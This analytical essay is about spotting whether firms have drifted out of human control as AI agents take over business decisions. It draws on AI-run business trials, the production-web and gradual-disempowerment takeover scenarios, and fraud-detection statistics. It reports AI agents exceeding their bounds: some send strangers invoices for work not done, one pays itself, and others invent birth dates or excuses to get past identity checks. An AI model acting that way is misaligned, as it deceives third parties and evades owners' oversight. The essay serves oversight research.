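The documented AI-run businesses are few, small and mostly unprofitable. The largest recent test comes from Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that three leading AI models devised and ran, five each. All 15 lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 on November 30. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. Anthropic's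 Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and earned most of its revenue from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, because it spent little.

Many new businesses lose money at first, so a loss in the first 77 hours isn't damning. Still, models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average bank balance of about $15,500.

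Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three existing digital businesses and runs them with a network of AI agents called Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's own early results from November. One business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. In July Skyfall AI had announced a plan to create the first fully autonomous company, but in the November system a human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions.

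The worst behavior appears in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told it to make as much money as it could. The models earned nothing from customers. After running into limits on outgoing email, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 used the payment company Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 also used Stripe after reaching its email limit, sending $81 of unsolicited invoices. Staff stopped both runs when they found out, and voided the invoices.

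That was misconduct by software but not organizational drift, because the models were pursuing the goal their owners had set, and the owners could stop them. Such misconduct can also make a map wrong. In a database of invoices like Italy's, Qwen would seem to have 50 customers, although none of them had bought anything.

| Businesses | Owner or funder | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' 15 online businesses | Andon Labs | Provided the money and platform, and did some tasks for the agents |
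| Andon Market, a San Francisco shop | Andon Labs | Signed the lease, employed the staff, carried out a dismissal |
| Skyfall's three companies | Skyfall | Set goals and approved the most important decisions |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses | Bottleneck Labs | Stopped two runs and voided the invoices |

Reports differ on how much people were involved. Faisal writes that Andon Labs' rules allowed no human help, but also that GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that agents were running businesses and hiring staff with no human decision-maker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes more human involvement at Andon Market. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the shop's AI manager, Luna, had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon staff told Luna to look up the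 policy and assess the worker, then reviewed and carried out its recommendation to dismiss them.

### Two arguments about economies that AI runs

The idea that deals among AI-run firms could be a warning sign comes from two arguments about whole economies. Neither involves counting one company's AI-run partners, so applying them to Company A extends them beyond their original scope.

The first is the "production web", a story by the researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how humanity could lose control without any single person or machine causing it:

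1. Companies hand more of their management to AI. The most automated ones respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively.
2. These companies increasingly trade with one another, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities.
3. Together with factories that can make almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the web is serving people or only appeasing them.
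5. By the time people are sure that it isn't serving them, they depend on it too much to stop it. It then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes a definition of such a process as "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". If one company in the web slowed down to consult its board, a faster competitor could take its place, and the web would keep operating.

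Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. If AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and paid. People also have less influence over these systems, because they earn less and so have less to spend. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. These problems then reinforce each other, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence regulation. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

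Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main cause of this shift, even if no AI plots against anyone, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose to companies that let AI make decisions, including the choice of suppliers. If they are right, a firm drifting away from human oversight might tend to gain new partners where no person slows a deal down.

### Testing the arguments against ordinary automation

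A fully automated company can still serve its owners. If its AI does what the shareholders want, it will probably deal with fast, automated partners, produce efficiently and pay out the profits. An outsider would see much the same partners if the company had drifted from its owners' wishes. Defenders of the production web scenario can reply that competition weakens the owners' control a little at a time. A board lets its AI consult it less often because competitors' boards have done so, even though all the boards would prefer to slow down together. That is plausible, but it makes who the company's partners are less important than whether its owners can still direct it.

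A more practical objection is that companies have used software to reorder stock and trade shares for decades because it is cheap and quick, and people often supervise it closely. When a supermarket's computer orders milk from a dairy's computer every night, no person on either side considers the order, but nobody would call that drift.

The evidence so far favors this objection. If the production web were forming, AI-run firms should be winning business through speed and trading more with one another. But all of Andon Labs' businesses lost money, and according to Faisal all 12 sales came through Google Ads. Bottleneck Labs' agents depended on a bank, Stripe and email providers, and email limits disrupted two of the businesses. The firms in these trials were small customers of large, established companies. However, three-day trials are poor evidence about what better models could do over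 several years, so they don't refute the long-term argument.

The comparison with milk orders is also limited, because a person at the supermarket chose the dairy, agreed on the price and can telephone to stop an order, while newer agents make some of those choices themselves. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were by then running seven vending machines in company offices and choosing the stock, prices and suppliers, though Andon Labs' staff could help with orders for a fee.

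Skyfall's system, Steve, can also change its own procedures, which a milk-ordering program doesn't do. When two of its agents kept handing the same website update back to each other, Steve changed its procedures so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. The change was sensible, and Skyfall says that the owner's rules limit all such changes. Still, the reassuring comparison with old automation applies to a link only if a person chose the partner and can still end the deal.

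### A scale from automated ordering to AI-run entity

It helps to sort businesses by what people still decide:

| Level | What software or AI decides | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated ordering | When to reorder, and how much | Supplier, price and limits | The nightly milk order |
| AI adviser | Nothing final | Everything, after hearing the advice | Dictador's robot "CEO" |
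| AI buyer or seller | Partner and price, within limits | The limits, and any larger deals | An agent that may spend up to $5,000 per order |
| AI-run entity | Routine commercial decisions | Direction and exceptional decisions | Andon Market, Skyfall's companies |
| AI-run entity that people can't stop | Everything that matters | Nothing they can enforce | No confirmed case |

Job titles are a poor guide to the level. Dictador, a spirits company, appointed a humanoid robot named Mika as its experimental chief executive, but human executives still made the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. The analyst should count only the last two levels as AI-run, because a broader definition would include almost every large retailer with reordering software.

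A business can also be at different levels for different decisions. Skyfall's system checks each proposed action against a set of rules, then runs it automatically, runs it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might let the system issue refunds of up to $30 on its own but require approval for larger ones. The analyst should therefore not just label the company but also record, as far as the evidence allows, who makes the decisions behind each link.

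Company A's side of the deal also matters, since its own AI agents may have chosen the partner. Links with AI on both sides need a separate count because the production web is about those links.

### Share of links and share of value

Two simple measures describe how much a firm deals with AI-run entities:

share of links = AI-run partners / all known partners

share of value = value of dealings with AI-run partners / value of all dealings

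Two of Company A's 44 links are with AI-run businesses, so their share of links is 4.5%. Their share of value could be far smaller or far larger. Suppose one is a broker that sells Company A electronic parts, and the other is a service that calibrates its sensors. Company A spends $300 million a year on supplies.

| | Small broker | Large broker |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases from the broker | $240,000 | $45 million |
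| Purchases from the calibration service | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of links | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of supply spending | 0.1% | 15% |

The average sale in Andon Labs' test was about $69, so a $45 million AI-run supplier is something to prepare for more than to expect today. The measure should report the AI-run share of purchases separately from that of sales, because a firm could depend heavily on AI-run suppliers while selling only to human-run customers.

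Both measures are sensitive to what the records leave out. If an outsider can find values for only $120 million of Company A's purchases, the large broker and the calibration service seem to account for 38% of spending instead of 15%. If Company A has 72 partners, like the average Italian firm, the records are missing 28 of them. The true share of links is 2.8% if people run all 28, and 9.7% if AI runs five of them.

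### Finding out whether AI runs a partner

Company registers list directors and owners, but not who or what makes the daily decisions. A landlord's record of Andon Market's lease would name Andon Labs, because Andon Labs signed it. An analyst has to look elsewhere for evidence that an AI runs the business.

The partner's own statement is the easiest source to check, but it can miss a great deal because many firms have no reason to announce that AI runs them. Skyfall planned to publish a dashboard of the agents' goals and decisions for each of its three businesses, but under an anonymous name and without identifying details. A customer could read the dashboard without knowing that it described one of their suppliers.

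Statements can also be exaggerated. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supposedly had as many as 1.5 million of them. Oreskovic (2026) reports that Wiz, a security firm, found about 17,000 people controlling the agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents, and concluded that most of the agents weren't autonomous. Figures like these are useless for counting AI-run businesses. Andon Labs, Skyfall and Bottleneck Labs together account for 25 online businesses, seven of them in a trial that lasted only three days. There are certainly others, but nobody can reliably estimate a world total from these 25.

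An identity scheme would give each agent a digital credential, signed by its operator, to present to other firms. If the credential named the operator, a partner could check it and would know whom to call when something went wrong. The analyst should count operators rather than credentials, because a human-run firm could have 200 agents with credentials and each of Andon Labs' businesses could create agents of its own. Agents without credentials would not appear in either count.

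Someone other than the agent also needs to verify a credential, because agents sometimes invent personal details. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms during Andon Labs' test, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. In a test with simulated replies, reported in Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why its user could not complete a bank's identity checks.

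Payment protocols for agents could provide better evidence. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the buyer signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may purchase. The mandate can show whether a person approved a particular purchase or only gave general instructions beforehand. Analysts want to know this, but the parties and their payment companies hold the mandate, and outsiders normally can't see it.

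Anyone can read payments on a public blockchain. Coinbase's x402 protocol, from 2025, lets software pay for a web service with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. The blockchain shows the amount, the time and the two addresses, but not which companies own them, and one company can have thousands of addresses.

Payments by AI agents also don't always come from AI-run firms. A human-run company that lets an assistant buy web data for a cent at a time could make 100,000 payments and spend only $1,000. Some payments also aren't sales. For example, the only revenue in Bottleneck Labs' trial was $5 that Grok paid itself, and similar self-payments on a blockchain could create any number of apparent sales. The analyst would have to remove self-payments before counting.

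These records can miss AI-run businesses too. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs gave their 22 businesses bank accounts and Stripe, which a human founder might also use. A count based on payments made through systems built for AI agents would probably have missed all of them.

Response patterns are the weakest evidence of whether AI runs a company. Some agents write in ways that few people would. In Vals AI's test, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days to recover a £350 train fare, including 50 to the office of one member of parliament. But in Bottleneck Labs' trial, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours, so a slow reply doesn't show that a person wrote it. An instant reply at 3 a.m. may come from a human-run firm that uses AI to answer email.

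Suppose a test based on response patterns detects 80% of AI-run firms and wrongly flags 10% of human-run ones. If AI runs two of Company A's 44 partners, the test would flag one or two of those and about four of the other 42. The measured share of AI-run partners would be about 13%, nearly three times the true share.

It is better to sort partners into confirmed AI-run, confirmed human-run and unknown. If the analyst can confirm that two of a firm's 44 partners are AI-run and 12 are human-run, the other 30 are unknown, and the AI-run share is between 4.5% and 73%. That range is too wide to support a conclusion, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 4.5% as if the analyst had checked every partner.

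### Why the trend and the way out may matter more

No set share indicates danger by itself. As more companies use AI agents, the share will rise for almost every firm, including those that serve their owners well. A change over several years is more informative, especially when compared with changes at similar firms. If other sensor makers also went from no AI-run partners to two or three, Company A is following its industry. If Company A's share rose much faster, and its own agents chose most of the new partners, the industry trend would not fully explain the rise.

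The trend can be misread because an existing partner can become AI-run. Skyfall buys existing companies, and in November it announced $2 million to buy five more. If one of them supplied Company A with software, the supplier's name and contract could stay the same while AI took over its routine decisions. An analyst who checked only new partners would miss this. Late disclosure can cause the opposite error by making an old change look new. If three existing partners announced next year that AI had been running them since 2025, Company A's share would appear to jump from 2/44 (4.5%) to 5/44 (11.4%), although nothing had changed that year.

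For each AI-run partner, the analyst can also count the human-run firms that sell the same thing at a similar price and could take over within a reasonable time. If that number falls from eight to one over three years, Company A is losing its ability to return to human-run partners, even if its share of AI-run partners stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues explain that human expertise can decline before AI is fully ready, because companies and workers stop investing in the skills for a task once they expect AI to take it over.

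This measure can also mislead. Some of the apparent alternatives may be AI-run or may buy from the same AI-run supplier. Others may have no spare capacity. Human-run firms may also disappear because the AI-run ones are better and cheaper. That would be ordinary competition, but it would still leave Company A with fewer choices if its AI-run supplier later caused trouble.

Whether a person can cancel a deal bears most directly on drift, which people can't readily correct. For a cancellation clause to work, someone has to notice the deal in time, have the authority to stop it, and be able to undo its effects. Bottleneck Labs' staff could void 50 invoices but couldn't unsend the 2,797 emails their seven agents had sent, and they acted only after strangers had complained. At Andon Market, people had the authority to deal with the late employee, but the lateness continued until they stepped in.

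Limits on single actions can still allow large losses. An agent that may issue $30 refunds without approval could issue 1,000 of them and give away $30,000, unless the owner also limits the total. People need a way to cancel an agent's actions even when its behavior hasn't drifted. In an early office experiment, Anthropic staff talked the company's AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

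Outsiders can see only part of a firm's dealings with AI-run businesses, because the rest of the information is usually held inside the companies. A material supply contract in a public filing may include a notice period and a named contact. A Form 8-K may show that a listed company has ended such a contract, which is better evidence than an unused notice clause. The analyst can also ask an AI-run partner for the name of the person who can stop an order after its agent has accepted it, and check whether that person exists.

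In the earlier example, the large broker's sales are 750 times those of the calibration service. Suppose six human-run brokers offer the same parts, and Company A's purchasing manager can cancel any order within a day. The calibration service has no human-run competitor, its agents and Company A's renew the contract automatically, and no sensor can ship without its data. The $60,000 link to the calibration service would then deserve more attention than the $45 million link to the broker.

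## Judging whether a change points to drift

Company A has lost 12 partners and gained 16. One of the new partners is probably a front, and another is a calibration service whose contract renews with no person involved. Before treating any of these changes as a sign of drift, the analyst has to compare how well ordinary business, human fraud and drift each explain them. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, although most of its steps come from established fraud work.

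### Five steps, from cheap to expensive

1. Confirm that the change is real. A renamed supplier, a confidentiality request or a revised database can each create a false exit or entry.
2. Compare it with changes at similar firms over the same period. If most of them changed in the same way, the cause probably lies in the industry.
3. Look for a stated business reason, and work out what else should be true if that reason is correct.
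4. Verify the new partners, leaving direct contact until last.
5. Ask who chose the partners and who could reverse the choice.

Most cases should end at step 1 or 2, which need only public records. Step 5 usually needs the firm's cooperation or an investigator with legal powers.

At step 3, for example, if Company A says it buys housings through the Vietnamese trader Halvane to save on freight, Halvane's containers should also carry other suppliers' goods.

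A false explanation can fit a company's published figures. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used SEC enforcement cases to test whether language models can spot such explanations. In one task, the model receives a company's original accounts, the corrected accounts and management's explanation of its results, and has to identify the real cause. For example, management might credit strong demand when the company had recorded revenue too early. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested struggled even with the corrected accounts, which an outsider wouldn't have while a fraud was under way.

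A change can have a true explanation and still be part of drift. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that companies could lose control of AI through many small decisions, each a sensible way to save time or money. If that is right, an analyst could check ten changes one at a time, find a good reason for each, and miss that nobody can now undo their combined effect.

### Why the map rarely shows who decided

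The Supermicro case shows how hard step 5 can be even for investigators inside a company. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, with illegally diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports the allegation that Liaw and two others sold the servers to a Southeast Asian company and arranged their shipment to Chinese customers. On a map, that company would be a new intermediary.

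Supermicro had already investigated itself in 2024, after its auditor, EY, resigned in the middle of an audit. EY wrote in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on the company's management (Fortune, 2026). A board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. But court records suggest that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A second internal investigation ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged smuggling.

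These investigators could read contracts and question employees. An outsider with shipping records has much less evidence, and a bill of lading doesn't record which person or software chose the buyer.

### What each explanation predicts

The drift column in this table is conjecture, since there are no confirmed cases to learn from.

| Change | Ordinary business | Human fraud | Drift | Fact that best separates them |
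|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intermediaries | Fair markup for a real service | Someone secretly owns the trader or hides where goods go | No person approved the trader or gains from it | Approval records, and what happened when someone tried to cancel |
| Circular deals | An outside customer eventually pays | Sales rise when managers need to meet a target | Volume grows although it serves no goal that people set | The agents' instructions, and who gains from the reported sales |
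| Partners nobody can verify | A small or private firm that staff have dealt with | Forged papers, or an insider among the officers | Agents opened the account and no employee can explain why | Who opened the account, and who controls the partner's bank account |
| More AI-run partners | Similar firms show the same rise | A manager uses them to avoid questions | Agents choose them even when they cost more and perform worse | Rejected offers, and whether people can still switch |
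| Loss of banks, insurers or auditors | Higher fees, a merger or an industry-wide withdrawal | A dispute over documents or missing money | Agents move business to firms that ask for no human approval | The departing firm's reason, and what replaced it |

Banks, insurers and auditors belong in the table because they often insist on dealing with a responsible person. A bank may want to know who controls an account, and an auditor may ask who approved a payment. A firm that had escaped human control might therefore lose these partners or avoid them.

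However, losing insurance is currently weak evidence, because insurers are withdrawing AI cover from many firms at once. They are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use standard AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If Company A's insurer added such an exclusion, the analyst should first check whether it had also added one to other sensor makers' policies.

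When an auditor resigns mid-audit and says it can't rely on management, that is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, but it still doesn't distinguish fraud from drift. At Supermicro, the later criminal charges were against individuals.

### Updating with odds

The odds calculation used for Pellridge also works for drift. Suppose 1 in 200 firms like Company A has drifted, so the starting odds are 1 to 199. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is at a firm that has drifted than at one that hasn't.

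| Evidence | Odds of drift | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/199 | 0.5% |
| A sign 10 times likelier under drift | 10/199 | 4.8% |
| A second, independent sign 5 times likelier under drift | 50/199 | 20% |

Even after two apparently strong signs, there is still an 80% chance that the firm hasn't drifted. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, calculates that if 1 in 100 people will be violent, a test needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its warnings to be right. At a rate of 1 in 200, the ratio would have to be 199. Current violence tests have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according to the paper.

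Signs that share a cause add less evidence of drift than independent signs. If Company A installed new purchasing software, it might gain both young trading companies and AI-run suppliers. Once the analyst knew about the trading companies, the AI-run suppliers might be only 1.5 times as likely under drift as without it, which would raise the probability of drift from 4.8% to 7%, not 20%.

In fraud research, for example, Walker's *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021) tested fraud models on 20 years of data about American listed companies. Yearly company records counted as fraud cases if they later led to an SEC accounting enforcement action, and about 1.1% did. Walker compared three ways to pick the riskiest tenth of the records: a machine-learning model, an older formula called the F-Score, and sales growth over four years. In each tenth, between 2.3% and 2.5% of the records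 were fraud cases. If the three methods had been independent, about 11% of the records that all three picked should have been fraud cases, but only 4% were (20 of 497).

Nobody can estimate such ratios for drift, because that would require labeled cases. The starting probability is a guess too. This table shows the probability after two independent signs under different assumptions:

| Starting probability | Ratios of 10 and 5 | Ratios of 3 and 2 |
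|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 51% | 11% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The answers range from 0.3% to 51% depending on the assumptions, so an analyst who reports "20%" without stating them would mislead the reader. The calculation is more useful for comparing signs and for showing how much evidence would justify an alarm.

Statistical methods for incomplete labels don't solve this. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses several kinds of links between firms to estimate how much fraud remains hidden. But the method relies on some firms being almost certain frauds, and there are no almost certain cases of drift. In simulations, it could also rank firms well while misjudging the number of hidden cases.

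Separating "drift" from "no drift" also hides the difference between fraud and ordinary business. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10% of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in a given year, with a margin of 7% to 14%. That category doesn't match misconduct involving counterparties exactly, but it gives a rough starting point. Suppose a sign appears at 2% of ordinary firms and at 20% of firms with either fraud or drift:

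| Explanation | Firms out of 10,000 | Share showing the sign | Firms showing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 8,950 | 2% | 179 |
| Human fraud | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Drift | 50 | 20% | 10 |

The sign is ten times as likely in a firm that has drifted as in one doing ordinary business, yet only 10 of the 389 firms that show it (2.6%) have drifted. About half are frauds. More signs of this kind would make ordinary business a less likely explanation, but fraud would still be 20 times as likely as drift. Only a fact that tends to differ between fraud and drift, such as whether any person gains, can change that ratio.

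### The verdict on Company A

Company A's turnover doesn't count as a warning sign under the first two steps, because its 12 exits are ordinary among its peers. The earlier checks also gave no strong reason to suspect four of the five young trading companies, including Halvane.

Pellridge is the exception, with about an 80% chance of being a front. If fraud is 20 times as common as drift, drift accounts for at most about 4 of those 80 percentage points. It probably accounts for less, because one of Pellridge's directors is also a purchasing manager at Company A and may be making money from it.

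Company A depends on the calibration contract and no person renews it, which is a weakness in human control whether or not anything has drifted.

The verdict is therefore probable misconduct at Pellridge, an open question about the calibration contract, and no good evidence of drift. The analyst should take the matter to Company A's board or auditor, not to the purchasing manager, and ask:

- Who approved Pellridge, and did that person know about the shared director?
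- Which of the 16 new partners did AI agents choose, and how much may the agents spend without approval?
- Who can cancel the calibration contract, and when did a person last overrule an agent's order?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking similar figures across the economy, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision. Company A's records should contain its own figures for both.

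A practical test would be to cancel a small order and watch for a few weeks. If the agents accept the cancellation, people still have some control. If they make the same purchase through a reseller, someone should find out why before concluding anything, because the agents may just be following an old instruction to keep parts in stock.

The board should suspend the agents' authority to spend money if staff close an account and change the agents' instructions, and the agents then rebuild the same dealings through another company, with no sign that a person arranged it or gained from it. Those facts would meet both parts of the definition of drift, so the board shouldn't wait for a more exact probability. A company's refusal to answer an outsider's questions wouldn't justify the same response, since most companies refuse.

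### False alarms across thousands of firms

A regulator that monitors thousands of firms can't follow up every odd detail the way an analyst studying one firm can. In an example from the Kelley School of Business, based on recent fraud models, 10,000 listed firms include about 60 frauds. The models would catch 42 of them but also flag 3,976 honest firms, so only about 1% of the flagged firms would be frauds.

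*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compared seven fraud prediction models, including one devised by Beneish, and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud caught. All seven were too costly for auditors, but several were worthwhile for regulators, partly because a regulator can open only a limited number of investigations.

Looking only at the highest scores helps but misses most cases. In Walker's test, 3.5% of the records that the machine-learning model ranked in the top 1% were fraud cases, three times the average rate. These were 27 of the 825 cases in 20 years, and the much simpler F-Score also found 27.

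Low precision can be a problem even when fraud isn't rare. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* tested nine machine-learning models on records from Chinese listed firms. About 14% of the records were fraud cases, but low precision still limited the models' practical use.

A drift test would need to be far better than these models to be useful by itself. Suppose it caught 95% of drifting firms and flagged only 5% of the others. Among 10,000 firms, 50 of which had drifted, it would flag about 48 of the 50 and 498 others, so fewer than 9% of the flagged firms would have drifted.

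Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on the first response to a flag. If it is a private letter that costs $200, writing to all 545 or so flagged firms costs about $109,000. If it is a $100,000 audit, auditing them all costs about $55 million. *Unearthing Financial Statement Fraud* (2026) gives some support for tolerating false alarms. It reports a fraud detector with 98.2% recall and finds that recall matters more than precision for the detector's economic value. A missed case of drift could also do a lot of damage. These are reasons to start with a cheap, confidential inquiry and not to publish a list of suspects.

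### When firms know the test

Firms will adapt if they know what analysts look for. NJCPA's *The Future of AI-Enhanced Fraud* (2026), from an accountants' association, warns that fraudsters can learn how a detection model behaves and adjust their transactions to evade it. People can also prepare for human checks. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have room for its servers (Nonpro Archive, 2026, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*).

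If a firm knew that analysts looked for trading companies under two years old, it could buy a dormant one that was ten years old. AI agents could find the same trick, since the research on these tests is public. Honest firms may adapt too, for example by dropping a good young distributor to avoid questions. A trading company's age would then be a less informative sign, and the test would have done some harm.

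Keeping exact cutoffs private helps, as does relying on records that the firm doesn't control, such as a bank's direct reply. Regulators could also inspect some firms at random, because a firm can't avoid random selection by changing its partners. Random inspections would give the first real estimate of how common drift is. If 1 in 200 firms had drifted, inspectors would need to examine about 600 firms to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

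### How to find out whether the procedure works

Past frauds offer a partial test. Researchers could give analysts the public records of companies such as iLearningEngines from before anyone accused them, mixed with the records of many similar companies and with all names removed. This would test how well the analysts separate fraud from ordinary business, but not whether they can recognize drift.

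Such tests can easily go wrong by using information that only became available later. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) describes a prominent fraud model that seemed to catch 16 frauds among its highest-risk firms, compared with nine for an older method. The data had given some long-running frauds two identities, so the model could be trained on a fraud's early years and then "predict" its later ones. After the model's developers corrected this, it caught ten frauds and the older method caught eight. Walker also added a four-year delay before a fraud could be used for training, because the SEC takes about that long to announce a case, and the model then caught only four.

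Official labels also miss real frauds. Gow notes that it's unclear whether even Enron was the subject of the type of SEC release these studies count, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

A second design is to simulate firms. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, generated 1,562,860 payments, of which 2,995 were criminal, and labeled only 14.5% of the criminal ones. This imitates real investigations, which miss most crime, but the researchers still know which payments were criminal. A drift simulation could work the same way, with AI agents running thousands of firms, a few of which would pursue a goal their owners didn't choose. Other firms would contain human-style fraud or go through ordinary shocks such as tariffs and mergers. Analysts would then try to find the drifting firms with most of the links between firms hidden, since public records omit most of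 them.

If the designers make drifting firms deal with young trading companies, a test that looks for such companies will do well only because the designers put that pattern there. To avoid this circularity, the designers should change only the agents' goals and let the agents choose their own partners, and the analysts should come from a separate team.

Results should include the share of drifting firms that the test flagged and the share of other firms that it flagged. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) explains that these two rates, unlike precision, can still apply to a new population. But rates measured on simulated firms may not hold for real ones.

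In the most convincing design, analysts would use public data to record dated predictions about real companies, such as "there is a 20% chance that no person approved this partner". Auditors would then check each company's approval logs, agent instructions and canceled orders without knowing the predictions. If the analysts gave 50 partners a 20% chance, about ten should have had no human approval. The auditors would also check some partners that the analysts didn't find suspicious, to learn what the method misses.

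With 100 companies and a drift rate of 1 in 200, such a study would probably find no drift. It could still measure how well outsiders infer who chose a partner and whether anyone can reverse the choice, because there would be enough of these inferences to count. But companies would have to volunteer their records, and those with the weakest control over their AI agents may be the least likely to volunteer.
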